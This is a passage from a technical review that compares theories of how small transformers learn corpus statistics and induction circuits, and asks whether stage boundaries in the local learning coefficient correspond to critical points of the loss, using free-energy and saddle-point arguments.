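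For LM2, this theory predicts that several first-layer heads will begin by attending to the previous token and that most of them will later move on to other things. Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token attention rise in some first-layer heads during LM2, well before heads 1:2 and 1:5 became specialists. The refined LLC curves of individual heads start out alike and then separate, which is also consistent with the theory. Neither observation shows that the heads were competing for the same pattern, which would require tracking each head's contribution to the model's predictions.

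The theory also predicts that the model learns shorter n-grams before longer ones, with a separate step for each. The scores for three-token and four-token sequences both rose during LM2, and the LLC curve has no boundary between them. Yüksel and colleagues found that the steps ran into each other when the groups were closer in importance, and that the model learned two groups at once when all were equally important. The differences in importance may also be too small in English to separate the steps, but nobody has measured them for this model. Without that measurement, the theory is compatible with both separate and merged steps.

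The artificial data also differs from English in that each earlier position adds its own contribution to the logits, regardless of what the other positions hold. In English, finishing the word "Linux" after "L" and "in" depends on the two tokens together. A single attention layer can only approximate this, although Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer model also began to improve on common n-grams at step 900.

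*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* also reports that larger models' predictions become less like those of short n-grams as they come to resemble those of longer ones. Smaller models' predictions eventually resemble those of longer n-grams about as closely, but stay more similar to those of short ones. A model with only 3.4 million weights would therefore probably keep relying on bigrams long after LM1.

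### Order, step 900 and plateaus in the loss

LM1 and LM2 occur in the order the theory predicts. Corpus bigrams come first because they need only the direct path, and longer n-grams come later because the heads must first learn which tokens to attend to. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since almost any account of learning puts simple statistics before complicated ones. A harder test would look for the context averaging that Im and colleagues' theory places between these two stages. The saved checkpoints could be used to force every head to attend evenly to all earlier tokens and check whether the loss is already lower than with the heads removed.

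No theory predicts the boundary at step 900 or explains why the LLC curve has a different shape there in the one-layer model. The theories describe a model's predictions and gradients, but none derives a value for the LLC.

Theories disagree about whether the loss should plateau, and the language model's run fits only some of them. The in-context theories predict long plateaus separated by sudden drops. The Markov-chain models show this pattern, but the language model's loss has no clear plateaus. Kunstner and Bach's analysis shows why text can produce a smooth curve. Predictions for common words reach bigram statistics hundreds of steps before those for rare words, so averaging hides any pause for a single word. Separate loss curves for common and rare tokens would show whether the average is hiding plateaus. If even tokens of similar frequency improve without a pause, near-stationary points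 probably had little effect on LM1 and LM2.

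## The induction circuit: predicted order of assembly and what was detected

The induction circuit is harder to learn than corpus statistics because it has three parts, and each is almost useless without the others. The parts are previous-token attention, in the query and key weights of layer 1; matching, in the query and key weights of layer 2; and copying, in the value and output weights of layer 2. Theories differ on which part comes first, partly because several fix the order in advance to keep the mathematics manageable.

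### From the output down

Bietti and colleagues tested the order of assembly by freezing parts of their simplified two-layer network. They removed the layer that learns global bigrams and trained only on the sequence-specific characters. This left three trainable matrices, one for each part of the circuit, and they froze different ones for the first 300 steps.

The copying matrix learned the right associations even when both attention layers stayed at their random starting values. The two attention matrices learned nothing until the copying matrix had been trained. An untrained head outputs roughly an average of the whole context. After a trigger character has occurred once, that average always includes the correct next character but may not include other characters. This weak correlation is enough for the copying matrix to learn. Once copying works, the attention matrices get a useful gradient.

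Matching was easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than previous-token attention was with the matching matrix frozen, although training both together worked best. The circuit therefore forms from the output down, with copying first, then matching, then previous-token attention. Bietti and colleagues also prove that one gradient step on each matrix, in that order, can build the circuit, but the proof assumes the order.

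Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive the order with all three parts training at once. Their model reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. The items and labels are new random vectors each time, so the model can't memorise any of them. If the weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 directions, and in experiments only three of these ended up mattering: $\gamma$ for copying, $\beta$ for matching and $\alpha$ for previous-token attention. When only these three can change, they always reach the value 1/2 in that order, after times that grow as

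$$T_\gamma=\Theta(N),\qquad T_\beta=\Theta(N^2),\qquad T_\alpha=\Theta(N^2)$$

Here $\Theta(N)$ means "in proportion to $N$, for large $N$". Doubling the number of pairs doubles the time needed for copying and quadruples the time for the whole circuit.

The correct label makes up about $1/N$ of the averaged context, so the gradient for copying is proportional to $1/N$. Matching also depends on layer 1 to indicate which item came before each label, which an untrained layer 1 does only faintly. An item makes up a larger share of the average at its own label than at any later position, because later averages cover more tokens, but that share is again only about $1/N$, and the two factors multiply. Once copying and matching are in place, previous-token attention gets a strong gradient and grows quickly.

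This is the clearest derivation of a top-down order. Its main limitation is that the data contain no corpus statistics. The proof also assumes that the question is always about the last pair, though the model cannot exploit this.

### Proofs that train one layer at a time

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that a two-layer attention-only transformer can learn in-context bigrams from Markov chains. They train layer 1 first, with a small fixed matching weight $\beta_0$ in layer 2, and then train layer 2, so the bottom-up order is part of the algorithm.

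Their gradient formula, however, supports the top-down account. Apart from a factor due to the softmax and a small error, the push on the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,g_{ij}$$

where $S$ is the size of the vocabulary, $T$ is the length of the sequence, and $g_{ij}$ measures how much token $j$ reveals about token $i$. In a Markov chain, older tokens influence the current one only through the token just before it, so $g_{ij}$ is largest for the previous token. But if $\beta_0$ is zero, the whole expression is zero. Layer 1 can't start learning until layer 2 does at least a little matching, and the proof provides that by hand.

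*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses a similar two-stage procedure for a transformer with MLP layers, training layer 1's position weights before layer 2's matching weight. The training proof covers only in-context bigrams. The paper's main result is that such a transformer can represent in-context n-grams of any length with two layers of one head each.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of proof to longer n-grams by dividing training into three stages. First a feed-forward layer learns which earlier tokens are informative, then each layer-1 head learns to attend to one position, and finally the matching weight in layer 2 grows. Each head starts with a slight preference for a different position, which determines the position it learns. Chen and colleagues say that they separated the stages mainly to make the analysis easier, and that training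 everything together gives similar results. This supports the predicted final circuit more than the predicted order of assembly, because a model could reach the same circuit by several routes.

These proofs establish that gradient descent can find an induction circuit. They are no evidence that layer 1 develops first.

### A stored 4-gram and an in-context bigram together

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, study the change from a stored pattern to induction. (This is Mingze Wang, not the Wang of the refined LLC papers.) The inputs are $L$ random numbers $x_1,\dots,x_L$ from a normal distribution, and the model has to produce two outputs:

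$$\frac{\alpha^*}{1+\alpha^*}\,x_{L-2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+\alpha^*}\sum_{s=2}^{L-1}\rho_s\,x_s,\quad\text{with }\rho_s\propto e^{\,w^{*2}x_Lx_{s-1}}$$

The first output is a simple 4-gram, which repeats the token two places before the current one. This rule is the same in every sequence, so the weights can store it. The second output is a soft in-context bigram, which averages the earlier tokens and gives more weight to those that followed a token similar to the current one. The number $\alpha^*$ sets the size of the 4-gram part relative to the in-context part, and $w^*$ sets how selective the in-context average is.

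The model has one head in layer 1 and two in layer 2. One layer-2 head attends by position and can learn the 4-gram, while the other matches tokens. Wang and colleagues train layer 1 to completion before layer 2 begins, so previous-token attention is already perfect and the theory can't predict which layer comes first. They chose a 4-gram because a finished layer 1 already supplies the current and previous tokens, which would make shorter patterns trivial.

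They then prove that layer 2 learns in four phases, assuming a squared loss, a long context, small starting weights $\sigma$ and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The times for the plateau and the emergence depend on

$$D=\frac{(1+\alpha^*)^2\,L\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^{*2}}$$

| Phase | What the model learns | Timing |
|---|---|---|
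| Partial learning | The 4-gram loss falls to 1% of its starting value or less, while the in-context loss keeps at least 99% | A bounded time that doesn't grow with $L$ |
| Plateau | The in-context loss hardly changes | Ends at a time proportional to $D$ |
| Emergence | The in-context loss falls to 1% of its plateau value | Also ends at a time proportional to $D$ |
| Convergence | Both losses approach zero | The 4-gram loss falls at least as fast as $1/t$, the in-context loss exponentially |

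A longer context dilutes the relevant tokens, so $D$ grows with $L$. A larger 4-gram part leaves a smaller in-context part, which gets a weaker gradient, so going from $\alpha^*=1$ to $\alpha^*=3$ makes $D$ four times as large. The logarithm comes from the query and key weights that do the matching. They multiply each other, so while both are tiny, each gets a tiny gradient, and they have to grow exponentially from $\sigma$. The position weight that learns the 4-gram doesn't start with such a small gradient.

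In the paper's own example, $\alpha^*=1$, $w^*=0.49$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $L=40$, which gives

$$D=\frac{4\times40\times4.61}{0.24}\approx3{,}070$$

The theorem leaves the constants of proportionality open, but a short calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives approximate values. Let $u$ be the product of the query and key weights. For long contexts, once the head's value weight has settled, the in-context loss is roughly

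$$\frac{(w^{*2}-u)^2}{2(1+\alpha^*)^2L}$$

Each matching weight then starts to grow at a rate of $w^{*2}/\big((1+\alpha^*)^2L\big)$, or 0.0015 per unit of time in the example. The in-context loss has fallen by 1% of its plateau value at about time 900 and by 99% at about time 3,200. By these thresholds, which the theorem uses, the emergence lasts longer than the plateau. Making the initial weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by about 1,500 units but does not lengthen the emergence, so the change looks abrupt only when the weights start very small.

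The example also needs very little matching. If the current token is 1, an earlier token that followed another 1 gets only 1.27 times the weight of one that followed a 0. By the same calculation, simply averaging the context removes about 94% of the in-context loss, and the model learns to do this before the plateau begins. This hidden step resembles the in-context unigram stage of the Markov-chain models.

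Because the two outputs are separate, the two heads never compete. Removing the 4-gram output while leaving the in-context output unchanged would not change when the induction head appears. The theory predicts that the 4-gram comes first, but gives no reason to think that learning it delays induction. A language model, by contrast, has only one set of logits, so its stored statistics and its induction heads can interfere with each other.

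### Competition, repetition and the need for two layers

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses this interference in a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. Each common token is often followed by the same partner, as "Alan" might be by "Turing", and the weights can store these pairs. Rare tokens get new embeddings in every sequence, so only induction can predict what follows them. In experiments, the model learned the common pairs first.

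Once it has done so, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the proportion of rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token has some other partner in the present context. This is the share of predictions that the stored pairs can't get right. If 10 percent of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner 20 percent of the time, the factor is 0.28. The circuit would then take about 3.6 times as long to form. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large.

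Competition of this kind probably did little to delay induction in the language model after LM1. The formula assumes that the stored associations make nearly certain predictions, which corpus bigrams rarely do. If the model started with near-uniform predictions, its loss at the end of LM1 was still about 6.2 nats, leaving plenty of room for induction to reduce it. The n-grams learned in LM2 may have caused more delay, since the ending of a common word is often nearly certain.

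The same paper also studies competition between circuits in a three-layer model, which can build an induction circuit from any of three pairs of layers. Small changes in the initial weights determined which pair formed the circuit. The two-layer language model has only one pair of layers but 64 pairs of heads. The refined LLC runs ended with different numbers of induction heads in different positions, which is consistent with a similar dependence on the initial weights.

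Much of the wait for induction may come from having to coordinate two layers. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) modifies attention so that each key and value can blend in the one before it, which lets a single layer perform induction. Olsson and colleagues had earlier altered keys in a similar way. On random sequences with repeated pairs, one modified layer learned induction much faster than two standard layers, and four standard layers were no faster than two. The change made no difference to learning fixed three-token sequences.

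Some of this speed could come from the blending weights starting at random values between 0 and 1, which will put some heads close to the solution already. Xu and colleagues point out that, with lucky initial weights, such a model can perform induction before it has learned any bigrams. Whether the model learns corpus bigrams first therefore depends partly on the architecture.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examine previous-token attention by itself. They train a single layer to output the previous token and calculate the most probable attention pattern for a given amount of training data. In their main example, softmax attention stays uniform up to about 300 training sequences, then jumps to the previous token. A simplified linear form of attention makes the same change gradually. Training with Adam confirmed both results.

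In the language model, previous-token attention rose gradually over LM3 and LM4, which together last 10,500 steps. The theory predicts a jump as the dataset grows, not as training proceeds. It also assumes that layer 1 is trained directly on the correct answer, whereas the language model's layer 1 has to learn from how the rest of the network uses its output.

### Why attention patterns appear from the bottom up

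Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token attention rise from LM3 onwards, and prefix matching and in-context learning rise in LM4. This looks like the reverse of the top-down order, but the theories describe when the weights change, and weights can change a lot before an attention pattern becomes visible.

In Muşat and colleagues' theorem, previous-token attention counts as having emerged when its weight reaches 1/2. The preceding position then gets $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$ times as much attention as any other. With 200 positions, that is 0.8 percent of the attention, compared with 0.5 percent if attention were uniform, a difference too small to notice on a plot. The weight would have to be about 5.3 for the preceding position to get half of the attention.

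Matching is even harder to detect because it depends on the output of layer 1. Suppose the previous-token head puts a share $a$ of its attention on the preceding token and spreads the rest evenly over 128 positions, the length of the sequences in the prefix-matching test. An induction head with matching weight $\beta$ then gives the correct position a score of $\beta a$ before the softmax. The next table uses $\beta=10$, which is enough for the induction head to put 99 percent of its attention on the correct position when $a=1$.

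| Previous-token attention $a$ | Prefix matching |
|---|---|
| 1% (uniform) | 1% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 70% | 89% |
| 90% | 98% |

Layer 2's matching weights are fully trained in every row, yet prefix matching stays low until previous-token attention has grown. Previous-token attention would also appear before prefix matching if layer 1 had developed first, so the order of the head scores can't contradict the top-down theory or confirm a bottom-up one.

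K-composition is closer to what the theories describe, since it is computed from the weights. The future induction heads 2:7 and 2:8 begin to compose with first-layer heads early in LM2, before previous-token attention rises in heads 1:2 and 1:5. A top-down theory would predict this order, but the K-composition score can't show which layer changed first, because a change in either layer 2's keys or layer 1's outputs can raise it.

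Predicting common n-grams in English also requires previous-token attention, so layer 1 can learn it without induction. Most of the induction theories leave this out, but previous-token attention was already rising in some first-layer heads during LM2. The top-down argument assumes that layer 1 has nothing to learn from until layer 2 starts matching, which is true of random item-label pairs but not of English. The language model may have developed its previous-token heads for n-grams and used them for induction afterwards. In that case the bottom-up order would be real but not caused by induction.

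### Testing each part separately

Researchers could use the saved checkpoints to determine the order in which the circuit's parts form. At each checkpoint, they could test one part on random sequences that contain a repeated token, while replacing the parts it depends on with ideal versions.

| Part | What to force | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Heads 2:7 and 2:8 attend to the correct position | Rise in the logit of the correct next token |
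| Matching | Heads 1:2 and 1:5 attend exactly one position back | Prefix matching of heads 2:7 and 2:8 |
| Previous-token attention | Nothing | Attention of heads 1:2 and 1:5 to the preceding token |

The forced heads should keep the value and output weights they have at that checkpoint, so that only their attention is artificial. If the circuit formed from the top down, the copying score would rise first, then the matching score, then previous-token attention. The top-down account would be wrong for this model if previous-token attention were already strong while forced prefix matching remained at chance.

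A new training run could test the cause as well as the order of assembly. Following Bietti and colleagues, one could freeze the query and key weights of layer 1 for several thousand steps and see whether matching develops anyway.

The existing previous-token score may also date previous-token attention too early. Bietti and colleagues found that this attention formed much faster in the first 64 positions than in later ones, probably because triggers tend to first appear early in a sequence. Hoogland and colleagues measured the score on sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, so it covers only positions where the pattern is likely to form soonest. Their in-context learning score, however, depends on the 500th token. Previous-token attention that late in the sequence might not form until LM4, in which case the gap between previous-token attention and in-context learning would be shorter than it appears.

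### Order, duration and step counts

The next table compares the predicted order with the run.

| Prediction | Main basis | Two-layer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics come before induction | Bietti and colleagues, *How Transformers Get Rich*, Musat and colleagues (2026) | Agrees: LM1 and LM2 come before LM4 |
| Copying comes before matching | Bietti and colleagues, Muşat and colleagues (2025) | Not measured |
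| Matching weights move before previous-token attention | The same two papers | K-composition in LM2 gives weak support |
| Previous-token attention is visible before prefix matching | The circuit's mechanism | Agrees: LM3, then LM4 |

The broad order agrees well, but only the proof in *How Transformers Get Rich* derives it from the training process, and that proof starts with layer 1 already finished. The order of the three parts is still unresolved.

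Relative durations are harder to judge. The bigram score reached its minimum at step 900, prefix matching began to rise around step 8,500, and the circuit was in place by step 17,000. Induction thus took much longer to begin than bigrams took to learn, as the theories predict. The rise then lasted about as long as the plateau before it. *How Transformers Get Rich* can account for this, but the ratio of plateau to emergence is a weak test of its theory because it depends almost entirely on how small the matching weights are at the start. In the example, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to about 0.001 would make the two equally long.

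The effect of context length would be a better test. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, doubling the context doubles the wait, while in Muşat and colleagues' model it quadruples the wait. The two results are compatible because the first assumes that layer 1 is already trained. The second assumes an untrained layer 1, which weakens the signal for matching by another factor of the context length $N$. Training the language model on contexts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens might therefore indicate whether layer 1 was ready before matching began. The differences would probably be smaller than either theory predicts, since the model also trains on the early positions of each text, where the context is short.

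No theory comes close to predicting the number of steps. With $L=1{,}024$ and the other values from the example, $D$ is about 79,000, which means 79 million steps at the run's learning rate of 0.001, but the language model took 17,000. AdamW accounts for a large part of the difference. Under sign descent, a simplified version of AdamW, a matching weight would go from 0.01 to 0.49 in 480 steps at any context length, and the plateau would almost disappear. Batch noise slows AdamW down, so its step count lies between these extremes, but nobody has derived where.

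## Whether plateaus in the coefficient mark critical points of the loss

A stage boundary is a point in training where the LLC curve levels off. A critical point of the loss is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. These definitions don't connect plateaus to critical points, but two theories suggest a link. In singular learning theory, Bayesian learning switches from one solution to another as data accumulate. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, gradient descent can pause near one critical point after another.

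### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability that depends on how well it fits the $n$ data samples seen so far. The free energy of a region $W$ of weight space is the negative logarithm of the region's total probability, up to a constant that all regions share:

$$F_n=-\log\int_W e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

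Here $\varphi$ is the prior, the distribution over weights before conditioning on any data. A region with lower free energy is more probable.

The volume law gives the approximate size of this integral. Suppose the best solution in the region has loss $L$ and LLC $\lambda$. The volume of weights with an excess loss near $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}d\varepsilon$, so the integral is proportional to

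$$e^{-nL}\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon\;\propto\;e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula,

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n+c$$

where $c$ collects the prior and other terms that hardly depend on $n$.

The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, but the LLC term grows only with its logarithm. With little data, a simple solution with a mediocre loss can therefore be more probable than a complex one with a good loss. With enough data the complex one always wins. If the constants are equal, the switch happens when

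$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\text{rise in }\lambda}{\text{fall in }L}$$

Watanabe's singular learning process is a series of such switches between neighbourhoods. In the final version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues call these neighbourhoods "increasingly degenerate", which must be a slip, since a higher LLC means less degeneracy.

### A crossover between a pentagon and a hexagon

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network so small that they could calculate its LLC exactly. (This is Zhongtian Chen, not the Chen of *Unveiling Induction Heads*.) The network is an autoencoder that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is nonzero at a time. Each input has a two-dimensional vector and a bias, for 18 parameters in total.

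In one solution, five of the vectors form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon. Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, which leaves 17 constrained directions that contribute 1/2 each, so $\lambda=8.5$. In the pentagon, the sixth vector and its bias are also free to vary. This removes three more constrained directions, so $\lambda=7$.

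The pentagon's loss is 0.06874 and the hexagon's is 0.04819. Chen and colleagues approximate the constants from the prior as 3.62 and 6.38. With these numbers, the formula gives the free energies below.

| Samples $n$ | Pentagon | Hexagon | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.5 | 61.1 | Pentagon, by about 730 to 1 |
| 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | Hexagon, by about 1,700 to 1 |

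The odds shift gradually, from 10 to 1 for the pentagon at about 470 samples to 10 to 1 for the hexagon at about 730. Leaving out the constants would move the predicted crossover to about 445 samples. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 samples, close to the prediction. Below 400 samples, they could not classify the solutions reliably.

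They then trained the network with stochastic gradient descent. The loss clearly plateaued at the values of known critical points, and the LLC estimate jumped each time the loss dropped from one plateau to the next. In this network, plateaus in the LLC estimate therefore mark critical points, though someone could have found them from the loss alone.

The starting point favoured this result, because Chen and colleagues began the runs with visible transitions close to a high-loss square arrangement so that training would pass through several critical points. Even so, fewer than ten of the 30 random seeds produced a transition. The LLC estimates were negative at the most degenerate critical points, although they still ranked the solutions correctly.

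### Data samples and training steps

Gradient descent never switched from the pentagon to the hexagon in these experiments, although this is the clearest switch in the posterior. Bayesian learning compares regions by their total probability, however far apart they are. Gradient descent has to move through the weights in between, so it can remain in one solution if the loss rises on the way to a better one. Chen and colleagues write that there is no necessary relation between transitions in the posterior and transitions during training.

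They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every transition seen in training corresponds to a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. The transitions they observed are consistent with this, except for two where the analysis was inconclusive.

The hypothesis doesn't predict when a transition should happen in training, and the step count can't simply be read as a sample size, even though the language model saw 100 new contexts at every step. During LM2 the loss fell by 1.22 nats per token, or about 1,250 nats per context. Even if the LLC rose by 1.66 million, its maximum for this architecture, the formula without its constants puts the switch from bigrams to n-grams at about 12,600 contexts, or step 126. The model was still learning bigrams then and didn't finish LM2 until step 6,500. The constants could shift the estimate considerably in a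 model with millions of weights, but the likelier explanation is that gradient descent is still building the n-gram solution long after the data favour it.

Both the loss and the LLC estimate fall during LM3, which doesn't fit the theory. If the true LLC also fell, then, ignoring constant terms, the solution at the end of LM3 would have the lower free energy for every sample size above 1, and there would be no crossover. Only the constant terms could produce one, if the later solution had a much smaller share of the prior.

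### Pauses near saddle points

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics describes gradient descent directly, so applying it doesn't require converting samples into steps. Training slows near a saddle point because the gradient there is almost zero. The loss still falls in some directions, and a tiny displacement along one of them grows exponentially until the weights leave and the loss drops. If the displacement starts at size $\epsilon$, leaving takes time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

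The theory is best understood for deep linear networks, which learn the strongest pattern in the data first and then add weaker ones, with a pause before each. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds similar behaviour in a simplified attention model with small starting weights. The outer weights grow first and take on a simple structure, while the query and key weights stay at about their initial size because their gradient vanishes at the first saddle point.

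In this theory, training pauses at saddle points, whereas the free energy formula assumes that each solution it compares has the lowest loss in its region. A saddle point has lower losses right next to it, so the LLC isn't defined there. The theories agree only on the usual direction of change, from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss, and neither predicts a stage like LM3.

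The language model's loss also shows no sign of a plateau. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at a rate of $\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$, so it must level off near any critical point. The published stage figures give the average fall in loss per unit of $\log t$, where $t$ is the training step.

| Stage | Fall in loss per unit of $\log t$ (nats) |
|---|---|
| LM2 | 0.62 |
| LM3 | 0.67 |
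| LM4 | 0.58 |
| LM5 | 0.32 |

LM3 is the fastest stage on this scale. Its two boundaries are only 2,000 steps apart, so long pauses at both would have made it the slowest. These averages can't rule out brief pauses, and AdamW would shorten any pause because it enlarges the steps when gradients are small. Recording the size of the gradient at each checkpoint would be a more direct test.

### In-context linear regression

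The second model in Hoogland and colleagues' study allows a cleaner comparison, because the best possible predictions are known. Each context contains pairs of an input vector $x$ and a number $y=\mathbf t\cdot x+\text{noise}$. The vector $\mathbf t$, called the task, is new in every context, and the model has to infer it from the pairs to predict the next $y$. The model is a transformer with about 50,000 weights and, unlike the language model, has MLP layers.

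The LLC curve again shows five stages. The table's last column gives the change in average loss at the sampler's perturbed weights, calculated as for the language model but with this sampler's multiplier of 66.7.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in $\hat\lambda$ | Change in loss at disturbed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | +0.02 |
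| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | +0.02 |

In LR1 the model learns to predict zero whatever the context. Tasks point in all directions equally often, so zero is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. The average squared prediction reaches its minimum of 0.1 slightly after LR1 ends. In LR2 the model learns to use the examples, and most of the fall in loss happens during this stage.

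The last column shows that the average loss at the disturbed weights stayed almost constant in these two stages while the model improved greatly, so the rise in the LLC estimate mirrors the fall in loss to within about 1 percent. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B when weak localization let the sampler ruin the model. The LLC estimates in LR1 and LR2 therefore provide no evidence about degeneracy beyond what the loss provides. This also explains why the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss curve.

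Of all the boundaries in both models, the one at step 1,000 is the most likely to lie near a critical point of the loss. In simplified attention models with very small weights, predicting zero is a saddle point, and the transformer comes close to predicting zero before it starts to learn from context. This evidence comes from the loss and the predictions, not from the LLC.

In LR3 and LR4, by contrast, the model's loss fell only slightly, while the loss at the disturbed weights fell several times as much. If the estimate were just the loss curve turned upside down, it would have risen in these stages, so its fall must reflect something else.

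Hoogland and colleagues found a plausible cause. The model's normalization layers, which have adjustable weights, rescale the residual stream before other layers read it. In LR3 and LR4, many of the final normalization layer's weights go to zero, along with weights in the matrix that reads out the prediction. The model then computes its answer from a few dimensions of the residual stream, and changes to many of the weights feeding the other dimensions no longer affect that answer. In LR4, weights in earlier normalization layers also go to zero, especially in the one before the first attention layer.

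During the same two stages, the model gets worse at contexts whose inputs are much larger than usual, though it keeps improving on typical ones. It seems to specialise in the inputs it was trained on. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC. To measure how much it explains, one could set the collapsed weights to exactly zero, freeze them and estimate the LLC again.

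The five stages appeared in all five training runs, with little variation between runs. LR5 is the least certain stage. Repeating an estimate of the coefficient with different sampler seeds gives a standard deviation of about 4.2, averaged over training, which is larger than the coefficient's change during LR5. The coefficient's fall of 44.1 during LR4 is much larger than that standard deviation.

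### What the Hessian comparison shows

Hoogland and colleagues computed the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian on 1,024 samples. These measurements do not reveal three of this model's four stage boundaries, and they sometimes move in the same direction as the LLC estimate and sometimes in the opposite direction.

| Part of the run | Curvature | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early LR2 | rises | rises |
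| From about step 20,000 to the end of LR2 | falls | rises |
| Early LR3 | falls | falls |
| From about step 120,000 | rises | falls |

The disagreement in LR2 is weak evidence because the estimate there follows the loss. It shows only that curvature and loss can move in different directions. The disagreement after step 120,000 is better evidence, because neither the loss nor the rising curvature in the steepest directions can explain the fall in the estimate. But it doesn't prove that directions changed from quadratic to quartic or became completely flat. Curvature could have decreased in thousands of shallow directions, which would lower the LLC estimate without changing the trace much, since the trace depends mostly on a few steep directions.

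### Linear attention and its staircase

Linear attention replaces the softmax with a simple product, which makes its training mathematically tractable. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a result by Zhang and colleagues on an attention-only linear transformer trained on in-context regression. The model learns one principal component of the inputs at a time, and the loss drops with each new one. Before a drop, an idle attention head aligns its key and query vectors with the largest component that no active head has captured. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) builds on Zhang and colleagues' work and starts the model with its weights already aligned with the components, so training only changes how strongly the model scales each one.

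The heights of the steps are also known. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) derives the final loss for each component. With $N$ examples in the context, a component of variance $s$ keeps this fraction of its original loss:

$$\frac{s+T}{(N+1)s+T}$$

where $T$ is the total variance of all the components. Suppose there are two components, with variances 4 and 1, and 16 examples. Learning removes 88 percent of the loss from the larger component and 73 percent from the smaller. If the model learns them one after the other, the loss pauses at 2.5, falls to 0.75, pauses again, and ends at 0.38.

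The regression transformer didn't learn in a staircase like this. LR2 is a single stage of 39,000 steps. The model's inputs vary equally in every direction, so no component is larger than another, and nothing in the data favors learning them in a particular order. The lack of a staircase is therefore compatible with the theory. Training on inputs with unequal variances would test it. If the theory is right, the loss should plateau after the model learns each component, and the LLC estimate should level off at the same steps.

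A model like that would also be better than the language model for studying critical points, because the weights at every pause are known from theory. Researchers could set the model's weights to a known saddle point, estimate the LLC there, and compare the result with the estimate from a checkpoint that training reached on its own. But the linear theory doesn't predict the falls in the LLC during LR3 and LR4, because linear attention without normalization layers has no normalization weights to collapse.

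### A general solution before a memorised one

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* applies the free energy formula to a case where both competing solutions are known. The researchers trained each model on a fixed set of $M$ drawn tasks, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768, and also trained a model with unlimited tasks. Their main transformer had 2.65 million weights, and each context contained 16 examples with eight-dimensional inputs.

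A model can solve this problem by ridge regression, which estimates the task from the examples alone and works for any task, or by memorising the $M$ training tasks and averaging them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does badly on new ones. For intermediate values of $M$, the transformers first came close to ridge regression and then moved towards the memorised solution, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose.

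The formula can explain this order. Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks but needs no stored tasks, so its LLC should be lower. Storing $M$ tasks takes $8M$ numbers, which would add $4M$ to the LLC if the loss were quadratic in each of them. Increasing $M$ also brings the two solutions' predictions closer together, so memorising lowers the loss by less. For both reasons the crossover should come later as $M$ grows, and with enough tasks a run of fixed length would never reach it. The researchers report that their LLC estimates support this tradeoff between loss and complexity.

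This is the closest match between a transformer and the pentagon-to-hexagon example, but the LLC estimates used very weak localization, so they need the same check as LR1 and LR2. If the sampler raises the loss to the same average level around both solutions, the one with the lower initial loss gets the higher estimate, whether or not it is more complex. Comparing the average loss at the disturbed weights for the two solutions would show whether this happened. The account also covers only a move to a higher LLC, so it can't be extended to LM3, LR3 or LR4.

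### Critical points for part of the model

In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues offer a working hypothesis for a loss with no critical points of its own: at a boundary, some part of the model is at a critical point for some part of the data. Write the weights as $(u,v)$, where $u$ is the part in question, and let $\ell_J$ be the loss on a subset $J$ of the data. The hypothesis requires only that

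$$\nabla_u\,\ell_J(u,v)\approx0$$

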